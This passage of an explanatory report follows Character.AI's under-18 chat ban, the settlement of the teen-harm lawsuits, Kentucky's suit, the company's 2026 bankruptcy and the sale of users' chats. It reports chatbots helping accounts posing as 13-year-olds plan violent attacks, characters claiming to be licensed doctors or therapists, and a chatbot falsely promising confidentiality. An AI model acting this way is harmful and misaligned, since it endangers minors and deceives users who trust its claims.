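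Character.AI, which was still defending the families' suits, made these changes without conceding that its chatbots had hurt anyone. Even so, they marked a sharp change of position. That summer Anand had told CNN that he was confident in the safety improvements made since the previous year, and had argued that nobody would mistake a character for a real companion because the app clearly labelled the conversations as role-play. Sewell Setzer's journal, as his mother's complaint describes it, suggests that a 14-year-old can fall in love with a character despite such a label.

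The ban may have hurt the company less than the word "bold" suggests, because fewer than 10% of its monthly users said they were minors. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) later gave a similar proportion, with more than 2.1 million of more than 21 million US accounts registered to minors. Both figures leave out teenagers who lied about their age, so the true share was probably higher.

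### Tests published after the ban

The Australian regulator's 2026 findings covered four companion services, and none had robust age checks. But the regulator sent its demands before the ban, so the findings are mainly evidence about the system Character.AI was replacing.

A test published in March 2026 also doesn't clearly show whether the ban worked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN set up accounts posing as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots, including Character.AI, and asked for help with violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that eight of the ten would help. Character.AI was among the eight, since the two that mostly refused were Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude. But an account with a 13-year-old's birth date should have had no open-ended chat after 25 November 2025, so the result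 shows a failure of the ban only if the researchers used Character.AI after that date. Futurism found that characters based on real mass killers were still on the site when the study came out.

The characters available to adults matter because some minors will pass as adults. In the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), researchers held open-ended conversations about mental health with five of the platform's most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters. They did not use minors' accounts, but a teenager whom the age model mistakes for an adult could use the same characters.

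Meta, a competitor, may hold some of the best evidence. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a *Wired* investigation which found that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex.

### Too late, too intrusive or too sudden

The ban came 20 months after Sewell's death and a year after his mother sued. Matthew Bergman, whose firm represents the families, still praised the ban. He said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen another company "take responsibility in this manner," though he added that chatbot developers still had to answer for what they had already done. The company answered the charge of delay by saying it had kept adding protections throughout.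 It had, but the ParentsTogether test came after most of them were in place.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a company has to collect information about all its users to identify the children. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* noted that Character.AI's terms allow it to share data with "vendors, affiliates, advertising partners" without naming them, and warned that age checks could give smaller AI firms more data to exploit. Using Persona and asking for documents only as a last resort partly addresses this concern, but not the objection to a model that analyzes people's private conversations to guess their age. In 2026, 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* described an angry revolt among users, who complained of "invasive age verification" along with new filters, advertisements and a worse chat model.

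If some children were as attached to the characters as the suits allege, losing them within a month could be dangerous, a concern that critics quoted by Fortune raised when the company announced the ban. The company's main answer was a falling time limit, which gave users nearly four weeks to adjust. Being able to read old chats may also have softened the loss. But the timetable was the same for everyone, regardless of how attached a particular child was.

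Many teenagers did not want to stop. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives and small developers trying to recruit them. On one such service, Seewa.AI, users could upload photographs, about a third of which the site had tagged as "intimate." Its developer said his moderation tool had flagged one conversation, out of thousands, as possible child sexual abuse material, but the Bureau had not verified that conversation. It is unclear how many of Character.AI's teenagers moved to services like this, but those who did may well have had weaker protection than before.

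In The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), researchers who had studied young people's use of the characters wrote that the ban had also ended creative, playful and emotionally expressive experiments. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposed blanket bans and age verification, arguing that they cut children off from beneficial tools. Ambrose preferred parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Character.AI had tried versions of both before the ban, but its parental tool was optional and easy to miss, and its filters often failed. Its experience is therefore a poor test of how well-built versions would work.

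## The January 2026 settlement, its public terms and the bankruptcy that followed

On 7 January 2026, six weeks after the ban on open-ended chat took full effect, the parties in Garcia told the Florida court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle," with the final papers still to come. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google had all joined the agreement. Court documents showed that the defendants had also settled the four other suits in Colorado, New York and Texas.

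### What the parties disclosed

The January filings identify the parties and the courts, and show that the agreement was meant to end all the claims between them. They do not disclose how much the families would receive or how the defendants would split the cost. They contain no admission that the chatbots harmed anyone and no promise to change the product. Defendants who settle rarely admit fault, so the lack of an admission means little. How the defendants split the cost matters much more, because Character.AI, unlike Google, was bankrupt nine months later.

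Nearly a week after the announcement, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center issued a joint statement saying that the families would continue their "education and advocacy efforts" and that the company would urge the rest of the industry to adopt similar safety standards. The families evidently kept the right to campaign, though they may have agreed to keep the terms secret. The company's pledge is too vague to enforce.

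The company had announced the under-18 ban ten weeks before the settlement. The two sides could still have negotiated it, since mediation can start long before a deal, but nothing public connects the ban to the settlement. The best evidence that the ban was not a settlement term is that a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that the restriction "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time," according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They had spent months investigating the company and had tried to agree on safety terms with it. They might not have known about a confidential promise to the families, but the company would have had good reason to mention one.

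### The Florida case after January

The Florida court dismissed *Garcia* and closed the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. That period ended in early April, and on 10 April the court granted the parties' request for more time.

By then, lawyers were arguing over the proceeds. On 12 February, the firm Newsome Law had filed notice of a charging lien, a lawyer's claim to be paid from whatever the client recovers. It covered any money that Garcia and Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., received from the case. The firm said its salaried employee Amy Judkins had begun working on the case around 31 January 2025 and had signed an agreement with the parents that February, entitling their lawyers to a share of any settlement. The parents and another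 firm, Normand PLLC, asked the court to strike the lien.

The court ordered Newsome Law to prove both assertions with documents. The firm's own records showed that Judkins had worked for a different firm, Newsome Melton, until April 2025, and the only agreement it produced was an unsigned draft. Newsome Law replied that the same lawyer had been the majority owner of both firms, and that Judkins's work had benefited the parents whether or not she had signed anything. On 11 June the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida wrote that "words matter" and struck the lien. The order doesn't give the size of the settlement or indicate whether anyone had paid it.

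The order also suggests that the parties had not yet finished the final papers, since it mentions the April extension but no final judgment. The court's document numbers allow for only one filing between the extension and the order, and the judge would probably have mentioned that filing if it had been a final judgment. It is unclear whether the parties finished the papers later, or ever did in the other four suits. In October, CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) still reported only that the company had "agreed to settle" the five cases.

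Some of those settlements probably also needed a judge's approval, which American courts generally require when a settlement is made on a child's behalf, in case the adults accept too little. The children known as B.R., T.S. and Nina were probably all still under 18 in January 2026. No approval in their cases appears to be public, but judges often seal such papers to protect the child.

### Kentucky's suit and the other states

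The settlement bound only its parties. On 8 January, a day after they announced it, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and both founders, but not Google, in a state court in Frankfort. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the suit as the first a state had brought over harm from a chatbot.

Coleman accused the defendants of breaking Kentucky's consumer protection and data protection laws, among others. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reported that he wanted an order barring the company from further deceptive or unfair practices. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, the data claim rests on the company's alleged failure to check ages or obtain parents'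 consent, and the state also wants damages.

The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint was among the first public criticisms of the under-18 ban. He alleged that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date, and that Stories, the feature the company offered minors instead, let them set up explicit, romantic and violent scenarios. He also accused the founders of releasing the app in September 2022 before finishing the safety work they had endorsed in a paper on LaMDA that February.

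Coleman may have an easier case to prove than the families did. They had to connect a defect in the app to a particular child's injury, whereas a consumer protection case can depend on whether the company misled the public about safety. The founders, who live in California, could again object that the court has no power over them. Coleman seems to have anticipated this, because he alleged that the defendants were one another's "alter ego," a phrase missing from Garcia's complaint. The case went to Judge Phillip J. Shepherd, and there appears to be no published ruling in it.

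By mid-October no other state attorney general had sued, but several had investigated the company. Bot Mutiny reported that they had found possible violations involving sexual and violent content, weak age checks and misleading claims about safety. The attorneys general negotiated with the company but "could not reach agreement" before it went bankrupt. Pennsylvania's medical board brought its own action on 1 May over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

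Private litigation may not be over either. In December, The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) listed lawsuits over suicide and self-harm among the company's current problems, though these may be the five lawsuits the company had already agreed to settle.

### Why the company ran out of money

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would close the platform if nobody made a workable offer. It told the court that it could not fund the business because of its high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and its dealings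 with regulators.

Character.AI's costs alone would have been enough to bankrupt it. Colin Adams, the chief executive, gave the figures in a sworn declaration, which 404 Media reported and Bot Mutiny summarised. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. Its total revenue, including subscriptions and advertising, peaked at $5.3 million a month, so even after deep cuts its average computing bill was higher than its best month's revenue. Salaries and benefits added another $19.7 million over those eight months, and by August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

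Adams had tried to close the gap. Besides giving up its own models, the company moved its chatbots to cheaper processors and cut staff. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Many employees left anyway because they doubted the company would survive.

Jason Koebler of 404 Media argued that many AI companies have costs like these, but that the largest keep raising money or can cover their losses with advertising revenue. Character.AI could do neither, and this is probably where the lawsuits hurt it most. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, reported that the company's banker said litigation and regulatory problems had deterred bidders. That explanation is plausible because anyone who bought the whole company would have taken on its lawsuits and investigations, though a banker who failed to find a buyer has an interest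 in blaming something else.

### What bankruptcy does to claims against the company

A company in Chapter 11 usually keeps running its own business but needs the court's permission for many decisions, as Wolters Kluwer (2026) explains. The filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. People who say it injured them must instead file claims in the bankruptcy. They are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the case, and share what is left with other ordinary creditors.

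The halt does not normally protect other defendants, so a family with an unresolved claim could still pursue Google or the founders. It also exempts governments enforcing public safety and consumer laws. Kentucky could therefore probably keep seeking an order against the company's practices, but it would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy.

The bankruptcy's effect on the five families who settled depends on whether Character.AI still owed them anything in October. If it had already paid, or if Google or an insurer was covering the cost, the bankruptcy may hardly affect them. If it still owed its share, they would probably have to join the other unsecured creditors.

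No public source resolves this. The filings that Bot Mutiny examined in mid-October did not explain how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits, and the company had not yet filed its lists of assets and debts. The families' lawyer, Matthew Bergman, declined to comment to CNN. The company's reference to "potential" liabilities fits unresolved claims better than an agreed debt, but it is too vague to rule out unpaid settlement money.

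### The auction

The company divided its assets into two lots. One went to Disney, which had agreed on 13 October to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, along with some of its own legal claims against others. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reported that the licence covers code for training and safety but excludes users' data and finished models.

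Disney had already agreed to provide support services. The agreement was dated 18 September, the day Disney announced that it had hired Karandeep Anand, according to the court notice that Character.AI reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Former Character.AI employees who had moved to Disney would help keep the platform running during the bankruptcy, and Disney had paid $7.5 million before the auction. It is unclear whether that money counts towards the $20 million.

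The other lot was the platform. On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated in Delaware the day before and offered $10 million. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

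Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. The company announced the next day, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that the bid was worth more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration." The News International put the cash at $24.7 million. The rest may include debts the buyer will take over, since its opening offer included some. A rival, Immersive Holdings, bid $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration and will get the platform if Smirks and Pangs fails to complete the purchase.

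The two winning bids total at most $44.7 million in cash, for a company that investors valued at $1 billion in 2023. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than $50 million. The company may have other assets, but it has been paying for lawyers, bankers and computing since October, so ordinary creditors can't count on being paid in full. They will have little recourse against the buyers, because the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims.

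### Who gets the users' conversations

Anyone who buys the platform also gets the accounts of people who confided in its characters. On 14 October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the court that any sale had to address this transfer. They cited the 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors, and argued that removing names would not make the chats anonymous, because people mention their jobs, homes and daily lives.

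The states wanted any buyer to use age checks that did not rely only on declared birth dates, and to remove characters that posed as doctors, therapists or lawyers. They also wanted users to have a chance to delete their data before a sale, and wanted chats used to train models only in ways that users and parents had agreed to. Rijo (2026) noted in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that none of the states' nine conditions appeared in the standard contract that the company filed for buyers of the platform. A judge could still impose them when approving the sale.

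On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. That argument is strong because, as Bot Mutiny explains, the law requires an ombudsman only when a company has promised not to transfer its users' data.

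Some of the characters had made such a promise. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a chatbot posing as a therapist that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A chatbot's generated promise is unlikely to override the written policy, but a teenager is much more likely to have read the promise than the policy.

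Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the opening bid from Smirks and Pangs depended on a court order letting the chats be transferred without users' further consent. By late November, 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale.

In its 2 December statement, the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the accounts were moving so that people could keep using them, and that no under-18 users' accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs. This is a substantial concession, but it protects only the minors the company can identify. The states argue that the company probably classified many minors as adults, because it had no adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. The wording also leaves unclear what happens to the chats of someone who joined at 15 in 2023 and is now an adult. The company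 did not explain what it would do with the accounts it keeps.

Removing accounts does not remove what the company's models may have learned from them. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of both the data and the models until it knows how the company built the models, since the company may have had no legal right to use some of the data. A long pause could shut down a platform that was losing millions of dollars a month. But once the sale closes, any misuse of children's conversations will be harder to undo.

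The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026. If it approves them, the company expects to complete the sales around 31 December.
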